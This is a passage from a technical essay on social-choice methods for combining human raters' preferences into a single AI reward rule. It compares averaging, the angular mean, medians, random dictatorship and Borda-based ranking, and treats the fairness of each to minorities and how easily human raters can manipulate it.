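When the groups nearly agree, the minority wins almost its full 30%. As the angle between the two groups' vectors grows, the average first moves further from the majority's vector. Beyond about 115 degrees it moves back toward it, because more of the minority's vector cancels the majority's and less of it pulls sideways. At 180 degrees the average is 0.4 times the majority's vector, which ranks every option as the majority would. Baharav and colleagues use this case to prove that the arithmetic mean can leave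 a minority with no agreement at all, however the options are distributed.

Small minorities lose proportionally more. At 120 degrees, a minority of 40% wins 34% of disputes, while a minority of 10% wins just under 5%.

One argument for averaging is that it lets the minority win disputes where it has a lot at stake and the majority has little, which may be better than winning a fixed quota of disputes at random. For example, if one answer has 0.3 more detail than another and 0.9 less caution, the majority's scores favour it by 0.3 and the minority's scores favour the other answer by 0.93. Multiplied by the groups' shares, these differences become 0.21 and 0.28, so the minority wins. But this argument requires a point of score to mean the same to everybody, which pairwise choices don't establish and scaling the vectors to length 1 merely assumes. Averaging also doesn't help a minority whose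 views are directly opposite to the majority's, since both sides then have equal stakes in every dispute and the larger group always wins.

### Reporting false weights

The analysis so far assumes that everyone reports honestly. Feffer and colleagues next let each group report any vector of length 1 and assume that each group wants the averaged rule to be as close as possible to its true vector.

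If the minority reports honestly, the majority, which is indifferent to caution, can gain by claiming to dislike it. Suppose it reports a weight of 0.93 on detail and −0.37 on caution, a vector 21.8 degrees from its true one, on the side away from the minority. The average weight on detail is then 0.7 × 0.93 − 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.5, and the average weight on caution is 0.7 × (−0.37) + 0.3 × 0.87, or 0. The rule now ranks every option as the majority would, and the share of disputes the minority wins falls from 21% to zero.

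The majority can make the combined rule point in its own preferred direction whatever the minority reports. Its contribution to the sum has length 0.7 and the minority's has length 0.3, so the majority can cancel the sideways part of the minority's contribution and still have some length left in its own direction. But the minority can turn the rule away from the majority's reported vector by at most the angle whose sine is α/(1 − α), where α is the minority's share. For a minority of 30%, that angle is 25.4 degrees.

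If the weights come from comparisons, a rater can lie about them only by giving false answers. To appear to have weights (0.93, −0.37), a majority rater would have to choose the plain long answer about ibuprofen over the version with warnings, which both groups prefer. The final rule would still rank that version higher, but anyone who read the individual weights would conclude that 70% of raters dislike caution.

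The minority can pull the rule 3.6 degrees back in its direction by reporting a vector about 94 degrees from the majority's true one, instead of its true 120 degrees. The majority then exaggerates a little more. The exchange settles when the minority reports (0, 1) and the majority reports (0.90, −0.43), because neither can then gain by changing its report alone. The resulting rule is again the majority's. These reports form a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, where "pure" means that each side commits to one report instead of choosing at random among several.

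Feffer and colleagues prove that this holds for every such equilibrium. If the rule were not the majority's favourite, the majority could get its favourite by switching to the report that cancels out the minority's influence, so the outcome would not be stable.

When the groups are almost directly opposed, there may be no stable outcome. Suppose a 30% minority is 170 degrees from the majority. The majority shifts its report 25.4 degrees away from the minority to cancel the minority's pull. But the minority is almost as close going the other way around the circle, so it can pull the rule further in the direction the majority has shifted. This leaves the rule 139 degrees from the minority's true vector instead of 170. The majority then has to shift the opposite way, the minority switches sides again, and neither group settles on a report. This happens when the groups are at least 154.6 degrees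 apart for a 30% minority, or 125 degrees for a 45% minority. The analysis doesn't cover groups that randomise their reports, so it doesn't show who would win in these cases.

### How realistic is the threat?

The majority can cancel the minority exactly only if it knows both the minority's report and the sizes of the groups. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group needn't collude, because individuals who know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups would choose suitable reports on their own. They ignore how little each person gains. With 1.3 million Moral Machine participants, no single person could turn an average of unit vectors by even a thousandth of a degree, so inventing a consistent set of false answers is hardly worth the effort.

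In a firm where five partners share one AI assistant, however, the fifth partner can turn the rule by up to 14.5 degrees if the other four agree, and partners usually know a good deal about each other's views. Organised blocs in a large population could have similar influence. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that annotators become strategic once they understand how a developer will combine their answers, and averaging is about as easy to understand as any method. Averaging is especially vulnerable when the size of the reported numbers is not limited, because a single voter can then move the average arbitrarily far, as *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) notes.

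Feffer and colleagues show that with more than two features, any equilibrium between two groups still lies in the plane that contains their true vectors, so the restriction to two features matters less than it seems. If the majority reported a vector outside that plane, the minority could do better by pulling the average straight towards its own true vector. This argument doesn't extend to three or more groups, whose vectors need not share a plane and whose members might form alliances.

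Assuming that all members of a group have the same preferences is a stronger assumption. Feffer and colleagues say the problems don't simply disappear when group members differ, which is plausible, but their calculations don't show how large the problems would be. Averaging does little harm when raters are alike, as they are in the preference data that Baharav and colleagues examined. The result for honest groups is still more worrying in practice, because it doesn't require raters to scheme or know other people's views.

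### Taking the median

A median is harder to manipulate than an average. Suppose raters disagree only about the weight on caution, and the rule uses the middle value. A rater who wants more caution than the median can't raise it by reporting a higher number, and reporting a number below the median can only move it further from what they want. Raters who always prefer the rule's weight to be closer to their own therefore do best by reporting honestly. Such preferences are called single-peaked, and a method under which no one gains by lying is called strategyproof. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* presents median rules for single-peaked preferences as a way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result on why voting rules for three or more options are open to manipulation.

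The median extends to more than one feature in several ways. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each feature. The geometric median is the vector with the smallest total distance to all the raters' vectors. No minority of raters, even a colluding one, can move the geometric median arbitrarily far. But *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* proves that individuals can still gain by lying, and that in general the method isn't even approximately strategyproof.

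The coordinate-wise median has a better guarantee, which comes from research on where to build a facility when people report their own locations. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) shows that in two dimensions, with an odd number of people *n*, the total distance to the facility can be up to √2 × √(n² + 1)/(n + 1) times the smallest possible. The excess is at most 12% for three people and approaches 41% as *n* grows.

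This guarantee doesn't fully carry over to weighted rules, because a rater cares about the direction of the collective vector, not its position, and can sometimes improve that direction by lying. Suppose three raters have weights (0.8, 0.6), (0.5, −0.87) and (−0.87, 0.5). The coordinate-wise median is (0.5, 0.5), which gives both features equal weight, while the first rater wants them in the ratio 4 to 3. If that rater falsely reports (0.93, 0.375), the median becomes (0.5, 0.375), which has exactly the desired ratio.

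This can't happen with two uniform groups, but only because the minority has no influence. In the 70/30 example, both kinds of median are (1, 0), the majority's vector. Feffer and colleagues observe that this might be considered worse than averaging, since the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

### Letting a random rater decide

Another remedy is to pick a rater at random and use that person's weights, a method economists call random dictatorship. In the example, the minority's weights would apply with probability 0.3, so on average the minority would win 30% of disputes. Raters have no reason to lie, because a rater's report matters only if that rater is picked, and then the rule uses exactly the weights they reported.

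Feffer and colleagues conclude that drawing a rater at random avoids both the disproportion and the manipulation, but they also report old objections to it. The philosopher Allan Gibbard found such methods unattractive because they leave too much to chance, and the economist Richard Zeckhauser doubted that they suit major decisions. A single draw would produce a readable rule, but the minority would have a 30% chance of winning every dispute for as long as the rule is in use. Drawing a new rater for each case spreads the wins more evenly, but nobody can tell in advance which weights will apply.

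Random dictatorship also produces decisions that suit people less well overall. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure a rater's welfare by how much higher the chosen options score, on average, than options picked by tossing a coin. On this measure, with evenly spread options, the averaged rule in the example gives the majority 90% of the most it could get and leaves the minority at −8%, slightly worse off than with coin tosses. Random dictatorship gives the majority 55% and the minority −5%. The minority wins many more disputes but gains only three points, while the majority loses 35, because the random draw does not depend on who has more at stake.

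Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, random dictatorship can lose nearly all the achievable welfare. This can happen when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. They found only limited losses in four real datasets, on kidney allocation, food donation, self-driving cars and language model answers, which they attribute to the lack of such lopsided conflicts in the data. We can't infer from these datasets how large the losses would be in a population that had such conflicts.

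Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one fixed weight vector can replace the random-dictatorship lottery, reproducing its average effect on every rater's welfare either exactly or as closely as desired. The system must choose between options with Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always taking the one with the higher score. When options are evenly spread, this vector points in the same direction as the arithmetic mean of the raters' weights and is short enough to leave many choices to chance. In that case, the lottery has the same welfare effect as the averaged rule with noise added.

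### Honest answers in learning from human feedback

Raters in RLHF compare options rather than report weight vectors, but they can still lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters whose true weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The system can choose option *a*, with features (0.5, 0.5), or option *b*, with features (0.75, 0). If both raters are honest, *a* has the higher total score, 1 against 0.75. The first rater prefers *b*, and can get it by answering as if their weights were (0.7, −0.7). The totals are then 0.5 for *a* and 0.525 for *b*.

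Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. The method maximises a cautious estimate of the raters' total welfare. In their construction, the strategic rater exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody, including that rater, cares about.

Preventing lies altogether can also greatly reduce welfare. The same paper proves that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible welfare in the worst case, however much data it has. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options, and either can be terrible for nearly everyone.

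Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that removes most of the incentive to lie. It estimates each rater's weights from their comparisons, with a margin of error. It then takes the median of each weight across raters, for every combination of values within those margins, and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable set of medians. The amount a rater can gain by lying is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, provided the comparisons cover the system's possible behaviours well.

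The guarantee depends on the demanding assumption that the system can adjust the average amount of each feature independently, for instance by adding caution without giving up any detail. That assumption removes the trade-offs that gave raters a reason to lie in the three-rater example, but it also removes many of the conflicts that a weighted rule is supposed to settle. The welfare guarantee relies on the median being close to the mean when there are many raters. With a 70/30 split, the median is (1, 0) and the mean is (0.55, 0.26), and adding more raters in the same proportions won't bring them closer.

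Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by considering only choices between two options. They prove that raters have no reason to lie if the system settles each pair by a separate vote in which extra support never hurts an option. One such method follows the majority on every pair, so the minority never gets its choice. Another picks each option with a probability equal to its share of the vote, which has the same average effect as random dictatorship. With either method, the developers give up a fixed rule that always picks the option with the higher score.

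*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) sets a more modest goal of limiting manipulation in methods that choose options by lottery. Groups may gain something by lying, but no group can raise the probability of its favourite option above γ₁ times its population share plus γ₂, where the two constants add up to 1. If γ₁ is 0.8 and γ₂ is 0.2, a group with 30% of the population can't push that probability above 44%, whatever it reports.

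## Rules that give each view its proportional share

Averaging the raters' weights gives a minority less than its share of the disputed pairs. Drawing a rater at random restores that share but leaves the outcome to chance. In a May 2026 paper, Baharav and colleagues prove that for any mix of raters, there are fixed feature weights that treat every view proportionally, provided that the options are spread evenly in all directions.

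### What counts as a proportional share

Baharav and colleagues use a standard called individual proportionality, under which a view held by a share α of people should agree with the rule on at least a share α of all pairs of options. To score a rule, they divide each view's agreement rate by its share of the population, so a ratio of 1 means that the view gets exactly its proportional share. The rule's long-run level is the lowest of these ratios, with agreement averaged over many batches. A batch is a set of *m* options that the rule ranks together, such as ten draft answers to one prompt, and it contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs.

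No rule can guarantee a level above 1. If two groups of equal size want opposite things, every pair decided in one group's favor is decided against the other, so they cannot both get more than half of the pairs.

The standard is more lenient than it sounds, because pairs on which the groups agree count towards both groups' totals. In the 70/30 example, where the groups are 120 degrees apart, the arithmetic mean's agreement rates of 86% and 47% give ratios of 1.23 and 1.58. The rule therefore passes, although the minority wins only 21% of the disputed pairs. With a 70/30 split, the arithmetic mean fails only when the groups are more than about 146 degrees apart. Baharav and colleagues acknowledge the "free wins" from agreed pairs, and in an appendix also compute a stricter ratio that counts only disputed pairs.

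### The angular mean

Their proposed rule is the angular mean, the direction with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to the raters' weight vectors. In the example, a rule that points *t* degrees from the majority towards the minority has the sum

0.7 × t² + 0.3 × (120 − t)²,

which is smallest at t = 36. The angular mean is therefore (0.81, 0.59). It agrees with the majority on 80% of pairs and with the minority on 53%, and the minority wins 36/120 of the disputed pairs, which is exactly 30%. The same calculation gives 30% at any other angle between the groups. In terms of answers, the averaged rule would give up a unit of detail only for 2.1 units of caution, while the angular mean would do so for 1.4.

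The arithmetic mean minimises the squared straight-line distances between the tips of the arrows, whereas the angular mean minimises the squared angles. The two measures are almost the same for raters close to the rule but differ a great deal for distant ones. Under the arithmetic mean, a rater's pull on the rule is proportional to the sine of the angle between them. The pull is strongest at 90 degrees and falls to zero at 180, so the raters who disagree most with the rule have the least effect on it. Under the angular mean, the pull keeps growing in proportion to the angle.

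Squaring the angles is essential. If the rule minimised the plain sum of angles, each rater would have the same influence at any distance, so the 70% would always outweigh the 30% and the result would be the majority's own vector.

The angular mean has no known formula, so a computer has to search for it. A simple method starts at the arithmetic mean and calculates each rater's pull on the rule, which is the rater's share times the angle between the rule and that rater's view. It moves the rule by the sum of the pulls, taking their directions into account, and repeats until they cancel. In the example, the search starts 25.3 degrees from the majority. The majority pulls the rule back by 0.7 × 25.3 = 17.7 degrees and the minority pulls it forward by 0.3 × 94.7 = 28.4 degrees, so it moves 10.7 degrees, to 36 degrees from the majority. With more features and more raters, the search takes many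 steps and may settle on a direction that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Baharav and colleagues say that convergence isn't guaranteed in general, but that the arithmetic mean is often a good enough starting point for strong guarantees to apply.

### Why no view ends up too far away

The central theorem is that the angular mean always lies within (1 − α) × 180 degrees of a view with share α. For a view with a 30% share, the limit is 126 degrees. Feffer and colleagues' formula converts this limit into an agreement rate of at least α. Mathematicians had already proved this limit for two features. Baharav and colleagues extend it to any number of features, and they believe this was previously an open question.

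The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the theorem were false and the best direction were 140 degrees from a view that 30% of raters hold. Since no small step improves on the best direction, the pulls on it must cancel. The 30% pull it towards their view with a strength of 0.3 × 140 = 42, so the other raters together must pull it the opposite way with the same strength.

Sliding the rule 108 degrees further away from the 30%, along the great circle through their vector and the rule's, takes it round the back of the sphere to a point 112 degrees from them on the other side. Their weighted squared angle falls by 0.3 × (140² − 112²), or about 2,117. The slide starts in the direction the others pull, so on a flat surface their weighted total of squared angles would change by 0.7 × 108² − 2 × 108 × 42, a fall of about 907. On a sphere the fall is at least as large, because the sides of a spherical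 triangle curve towards each other and keep its corners closer together. The new direction therefore has a smaller sum than the supposed best one, which is impossible.

The slide is 2α × 180 degrees long, and with that length the argument works for every share and every angle above the limit. At exactly 126 degrees, the bound on the total change is zero.

The theorem assumes that raters report their true weights, and the angular mean does not remove the incentive to lie. In the example, the majority can make the rule match its own true vector by reporting (0.62, −0.78), which is 51 degrees from that vector on the side away from the minority. Under the arithmetic mean, a lie of 22 degrees was enough. With the angular mean, the majority has to claim that it dislikes caution more than it likes detail, which would be harder to keep up over a long series of comparisons.

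### Fair shares within a single batch

A rule can be fair on average and still treat someone badly in every batch of options. Suppose two equal groups have opposite views and the rule sides with each group on half of all pairs, so its long-run level is 1. If the options arrive two at a time, each batch contains a single pair, and one of the groups gets nothing from that batch.

Baharav and colleagues therefore also define a per-batch level. They take the worst-off view's ratio in each batch and average these ratios over batches. The per-batch level can never be higher than the long-run level, and for the two equal groups it is 0.

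They prove that no fixed weighted rule can guarantee a per-batch level of 1, even when every group is due a whole number of pairs. Suppose each batch has ten options, and so 45 pairs, and two groups with opposite views make up 1/45 and 44/45 of the population. The small group is due one pair and the large group 44. The worse-off group's ratio can't exceed 1 in any batch, because any extra pair for one group comes out of the other's share. With some probability, the ten options lie almost on a straight line. A weighted rule can only rank such options from one end to the other, so one group gets all 45 pairs and the other gets none, which brings the average ratio below 1.

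Larger batches reduce the problem, because many options are unlikely to line up. For a batch with an even number of options *m* and a population with *n* distinct views, the per-batch level falls short of the long-run level by at most

√(ln n / m) / α_min,

where α_min is the smallest share. A second version of the bound uses the number of features in place of the number of views. Both hold for any fixed weighted rule and however the options are spread. Quadrupling the batch size halves the bound.

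The bound is weak when shares are small, although Baharav and colleagues cite it in describing the loss from a fixed rule as surprisingly small. For the 70/30 split, the bound is 0.88 with ten options and 0.09 with a thousand. For 404 raters with equal shares, it drops below 0.1 only with about 98 million options per batch. A related result in the paper is more useful because it does not depend on the rater's share. In a batch of 100 options, a given rater's agreement rate has less than a 2% chance of falling more than 20 percentage points below its long-run average.

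### Buying places in the ranking

A method can meet the per-batch standard if it may build each ranking from scratch. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2025) introduces one such method, Proportional Sequential Borda. It works on complete rankings of a batch, without using features, and treats places in the final ranking as goods that the raters buy.

Each rater starts with a budget equal to their share of the pairs in the batch. In every round, each rater gives each remaining option points equal to the number of remaining options they place below it, multiplied by their remaining budget. The option with the most points in total takes the next place. The number of options still below it is then deducted from the raters' budgets, split in proportion to the points each rater gave it, as far as their budgets allow.

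In Lederer's example, the ranking A, B, C, D, E has 60% of the weight and the ranking D, E, A, C, B has 40%. Five options make ten pairs, so their budgets are 6 and 4.

| Place | Budgets before the round | Winner | Price | First ranking pays | Second ranking pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 and 4 | A | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 and 3 | D | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.25 and 0.75 | B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
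| 4 | 0.25 and 0.75 | E | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.25 and 0 | C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the budget spent on A comes from the first ranking, which leaves the two rankings with equal amounts left. The second ranking's top item, D, then takes second place. The resulting order, A, D, B, E, C, agrees with the first ranking on seven pairs and with the second on six, while their proportional shares were six and four.

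Lederer proves that no rater pays more for an option than the number of pairs it wins them, and that the raters together leave less than one unit of money unspent. Each rater therefore wins at least as many pairs as they have units of money in their budget, rounded down.

The Squared Kemeny rule, an earlier method, lacks this guarantee. It chooses the ranking with the smallest weighted sum of squared disagreement counts, a definition close to that of the angular mean. Baharav and colleagues show that fixed weights chosen to minimise the same quantity approach the angular mean as batches grow. But when the rule ranks one batch at a time, its result can contradict a group's ranking on every pair of options. Lederer gives an example with five options and four rankings, with shares of 10%, 30%, 30% and 30%, in which the rule picks the exact reverse of the 10% ranking.

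Proportional Sequential Borda provides its guarantee but gives no readable rule. Its rankings may not match any set of feature weights, and whether one answer beats another can depend on which other answers are in the batch. The guarantee is also weak for small batches, because the number of pairs it promises is rounded down. With two answers there is only one pair, so any group smaller than the whole population is guaranteed nothing. With 404 equal raters, a single rater is guaranteed nothing until a batch contains at least 29 answers.

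### Results with real raters

Baharav and colleagues tested the arithmetic mean, the angular mean, the geometric median, the Borda count and Proportional Sequential Borda on three sets of learned weights. One set came from 19 raters who judged which charities should receive surplus food, and another from 404 who judged kidney patients. The third came from the Moral Machine data, and its 137 "voters" are countries. The researchers pooled the answers from each country with at least 1,000 responses and fitted one set of weights per country, whereas *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* had modelled each person separately. Pooling hides any conflict within a country, which probably helps explain why the countries look so alike. For each test, the researchers drew 2,000 batches of ten artificial options at random from a uniform distribution.

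On the original weights, all five methods did about equally well. The three sets of fixed weights were within 1 degree of each other for the Moral Machine, 5 degrees for food donation and 6 degrees for kidneys. Baharav and colleagues also prove that the arithmetic and angular means must be close to each other when the raters are. For example, if every rater is within 20 degrees of some common direction, the two means are at most 3.4 degrees apart.

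The scores are hard to interpret because each is a ratio to a share of 1/*n*. The angular mean scores 135 on the kidney data and 11 on the food data. Dividing by the number of raters gives the worst-off rater's agreement rate, which is lower for kidneys (33%) than for food (58%). With 404 raters, a rule can therefore score 135 times the required minimum and still agree with one of them less often than a coin toss would.

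To create more disagreement, the researchers kept only two features per dataset, choosing the pair that made the angles between raters vary most. For food, these were time since the last donation and total donations received; for kidneys, past alcoholism and criminal record; and for the Moral Machine, the numbers of large women and male executives. The average angle between raters rose to between 78 and 86 degrees, and some raters in each dataset were now almost exactly opposed. The table gives the worst-off rater's long-run agreement rate.

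| Two-feature data | Share due | Arithmetic mean | Angular mean | Geometric median | Borda count | Proportional Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food donation (19 raters) | 5.3% | 10% | 15% | 3.7% | 8.9% | 30% |
| Kidneys (404 raters) | 0.25% | 0.07% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 19% |
| Moral Machine (137 countries) | 0.73% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 3.3% | 22% |

The angular mean is the only fixed rule that gives every rater their share in all three datasets, but the geometric median does better on the kidney data, and the Borda count does better on both the kidney and the Moral Machine data. The per-batch levels are somewhat lower. The angular mean's score drops from 3.3 to 2.1 on the kidney data and from 1.9 to 1.0 on the Moral Machine data, which is only just enough.

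Agreeing with the rule on 0.8% of pairs gives the worst-off kidney rater very little representation. Proportional Sequential Borda achieves 19% for the worst-off rater among the same people. Most of the difference comes from keeping the weights fixed. With two features, a rater whose weights point directly away from the rule's disagrees with it on every pair. If 404 raters were evenly spaced around the circle, they would be 0.9 degrees apart, and any fixed rule would have someone within 0.45 degrees of its exact opposite. However the weights were averaged, that person would at best agree with the rule on 1 in 404 pairs, which is the share that individual proportionality requires.

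In a harder test, the researchers drew small random samples from the two-feature data and kept only those with very uneven angles between raters, which produced a few widely separated clusters. As the samples grew, the scores of the angular mean and Proportional Sequential Borda rose roughly in line with the number of raters, *n*, so the worst-off rater's agreement rate stayed about the same. The other three methods scored near 1 and often below it, so their worst-off rater's agreement rate fell towards 1/*n* or less. The Borda count did worse than the angular mean here, although it can adapt to each batch. This test is the best evidence for the angular mean, but its populations were selected for conflict, and no sample of the original features passed the same filter.

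Raters had equal shares in all these tests. Baharav and colleagues repeated the main comparison with shares drawn at random, once per dataset. They conclude that the order of the rules is unchanged, but their figures are more mixed. On the two-feature Moral Machine data, the arithmetic mean scored 2.4 and the angular mean 1.5. On the two-feature kidney data, the angular mean's per-batch level was 0.8, which is below the standard.

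### Opposite views

The calculations for the next two cases do not come from the paper, but they use its definitions. Suppose first that 70% of raters have weights (1, 0) and 30% have (−1, 0), so one group wants detail, the other wants brevity, and nobody cares about caution. The arithmetic mean matches the majority's preference on every pair. The angular mean is 54 degrees from the majority, at (0.59, 0.81), and matches the majority's preference on exactly 70% of pairs and the minority's on the other 30%.

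The rule does this by giving most of its weight to caution. Differences in caution then settle some disputes about detail in the minority's favour, much as a coin toss would. The minority wins when the answers differ a lot in caution and less in detail, so it tends to win the pairs where it has less at stake. On average, the difference in detail is only about 60% as large in the pairs the minority wins as in those the majority wins. Anyone reading the weights would also conclude that these people care mainly about caution.

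The weights (0.59, −0.81) are equally good, because they make the same angles with both groups. An arbitrary tie-break then determines whether the system rewards or penalises caution. With more than two features, infinitely many directions tie.

Exact opposites are rare, but nearly opposite views make the rule unstable. If the minority points 170 degrees from the majority on the side of more caution, the angular mean gives caution a weight of 0.78. If the minority then shifts by 20 degrees, from mildly liking caution (0.17) to mildly disliking it (−0.17), the angular mean's weight flips to −0.78. A 20-degree error is quite possible when researchers estimate weights from a few dozen comparisons.

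### Similar views that are not identical

The second case concerns which raters count as holding the same view. If 30 out of 100 raters have identical weights, the theorem guarantees them 30% of pairs. If their weights differ even slightly, each rater counts as holding a separate view, and the theorem guarantees each of them only 1%.

The angular mean itself changes little when the minority's weights are similar rather than identical. If 70 raters are at (1, 0) and the other 30 are spread evenly between 115 and 125 degrees away, the rule still points 36 degrees from the majority, and each of the 30 agrees with it on between 51% and 56% of pairs. The theorem doesn't explain why this tight cluster does well, and it doesn't rule out that another would do badly. Learned weights are almost never identical, so for the 1.3 million individuals in the Moral Machine data, the formal guarantee would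 be agreement on about one pair in 1.3 million.

Such a small guarantee is also easy to lose. Baharav and colleagues prove that if a rule is some number of degrees away from the angular mean, each rater's agreement rate drops by at most that number divided by 180. An error of 9 degrees therefore lowers it by at most 5 percentage points, which is probably tolerable for a group with a 30% guarantee. But one of 404 equal raters has a guarantee of only 0.25%, and an error of less than half a degree could eliminate it.

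Lederer considers a stronger standard for groups. If some raters have a combined share α, the final ranking should order at least a share α of pairs in a way that at least one of them supports. This is close to what one would want when the raters have similar rankings, because they support nearly the same orders. It means little when their rankings differ widely, since if two of them have opposite rankings, one or the other supports the order of every pair.

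Proportional Sequential Borda can fail this standard. A variant called the Flow-adjusting Borda rule meets it by using a more complex method of charging raters. Both rules guarantee that the members of any group agree with the ranking, on average, on a percentage of pairs that is at least about a quarter of the group's percentage of raters. For a group containing 30% of raters, that is 7.5% of pairs. Baharav and colleagues say Proportional Sequential Borda gives any fraction of the electorate roughly the same fraction of pairs, which is a stronger guarantee than Lederer proves.

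### Options that are not evenly spread

The angular mean's guarantee depends on options being spread evenly in all directions. If every extra unit of detail comes with one unit less caution, the angular mean in the 70/30 example adds 0.81 for the detail and subtracts 0.59 for the lost caution, so the majority wins every time, as it does under the arithmetic mean.

Milder imbalances do less damage. Suppose detail and caution vary equally and follow a normal distribution. If their correlation is −0.8, so that detailed answers tend to lack caution, the minority still wins 29.5% of disputed pairs and agrees with the rule on 39% of all pairs. At −0.95, its agreement rate drops to 27%, below its share. At +0.8, it wins only 22% of disputed pairs, but disputes are so much rarer that it agrees with the rule on 70% of all pairs.

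Baharav and colleagues ran similar tests on the two-feature versions of their datasets and on two smaller kidney studies. They stretched the spread of options along one of four directions, by a factor of up to about seven, and report that the angular mean remained proportional throughout. They didn't test spreads in which options bunch up on one side, or data with as many features as real text.

If the options are merely stretched, a developer can rescale the features to even out their spread, convert the raters' weights to match, take the angular mean of those weights and convert the result back. The theorem then holds again. But the collective weights now depend on which options the system is likely to encounter as well as on what the raters want. If developers use the rule to train a language model, the model's answers will change, and weights that were proportional for the old answers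 may not be proportional for the new ones.

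## Fitting one rule to everyone's pooled judgments

The arithmetic and angular means both start from a separate weight vector for each rater. Standard RLHF does without these vectors and fits a single score to everyone's pooled comparisons, which settles conflicts by an implicit voting rule. (Raters who supply more labels therefore count for more.)

### The voting rule behind the Bradley–Terry model

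Each comparison in the pool adds

log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

to the Bradley–Terry loss, where r is an option's score. This amount is close to zero when the chosen option scores much higher, and it grows steadily as the rejected option pulls ahead. The developers look for the scores with the smallest total loss, which are also the scores that make the raters' choices most probable.

If data are unlimited, every pair comes up equally often, and each option can have any score, the fitted scores rank the options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is the number of times a rater ranks it above another option. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation in the proof of this result to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose 1929 paper predates the Bradley–Terry model.

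The proof is short. At the best scores, no small change to any option's score can lower the loss. Raising a score reduces the loss where the model predicts too few wins for the option and increases it where the model predicts too many. These effects cancel exactly when

predicted wins against all rivals = actual wins against all rivals,

where an option's actual win against a rival is the share of raters who prefer it. The right-hand side is the option's Borda count divided by the number of raters. The left-hand side is larger for options with higher scores, because they have a better predicted chance against any given rival. So the scores and the Borda counts put the options in the same order.

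Suppose three raters rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A. If each rater gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third, A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C gets 2 × 1 = 2. The fitted scores are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C.

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first option | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
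| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model's percentages are wrong for every pair but sum to the right totals. A's two percentages, for example, add up to 120% in both columns. The model ranks B first, although a majority of raters prefer A to each of its rivals. This result is defensible because every rater ranks B first or second, while two rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options over divisive ones, and that its critics say this rewards blandness.

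The Borda count also depends on which other options are in the pool. Without C, A would beat B by three votes to two, so B wins only because the pool includes C, which every rater ranks below B. If the pool also contained a near-copy of A that every rater ranked just below A, A would beat B by 11 points to 9. The winner can therefore depend on how many versions of an answer are in the sample. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers is closer to it than to any other sampled answer. Near-copies then share weight instead of each counting in full, but someone has to decide how to measure the distance between answers.

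Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the model. What seems like data cleaning changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat in majority contests. A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so the outcome reverses and A wins.

### When the score must be a weighted sum

Scores set separately for each option don't help with new answers, so developers need a score that depends on features. But if that score must be a weighted sum of the features, they can no longer adjust one option's score without changing others. Ge and colleagues call the study of such rules linear social choice and test the rules against two standard requirements.

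Pareto optimality requires the rule to rank *a* above *b* whenever every rater does. The Borda count always satisfies this, because each rater who ranks *a* above *b* gives *a* at least one more point. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, whenever such a ranking exists and some set of feature weights can produce it.

Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a weighted sum to pooled choices can violate both demands. This holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and practically every other convex loss in use. A convex loss curve never bends downwards, which makes the best fit easy to find. The proof uses six answers, but four are enough to show the problem with the 70/30 groups from earlier sections. The majority has weights (1, 0) and the minority has (−0.5, 0.87). Every rater compares every pair and always chooses the answer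 their weights favour.

| Answer | Detail | Caution | Majority's rank | Minority's rank | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and breezy | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 1.05 |
| Breezy | 0.1 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 0.43 |
| Plain with a warning | 0.05 | 0.2 | 3 | 1 | −0.04 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss gives the weights (0.69, −0.36). Everyone ranks the plain answer with a warning above the plain answer without one, but the fitted rule reverses them. The rule also violates pairwise majority consistency, because its ranking differs from the majority's, which the weights (1, 0) would produce.

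The rule penalises caution even though nobody in this population dislikes it. The majority chooses the breezy answer over the plain one for its 0.1 extra detail, but the pool contains only their 70 votes, not the reason for them or the strength of the preference. Since the two answers hardly differ in detail and differ a lot in caution, the best fit accounts for the votes with a negative weight on caution. The unanimous pair raises that weight only slightly, because the two plain answers are so similar that almost any weights give them similar scores.

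Later training can magnify even a gap of 0.04. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised version, training multiplies the odds between two answers by e^(β × gap), where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. With β at 50, the odds of the plain answer over the version with a warning rise more than sixfold. The negative weight does more damage on new answers. If one answer has 0.1 more detail and 1 more caution than another, everyone prefers it, but the rule scores it 0.29 lower.

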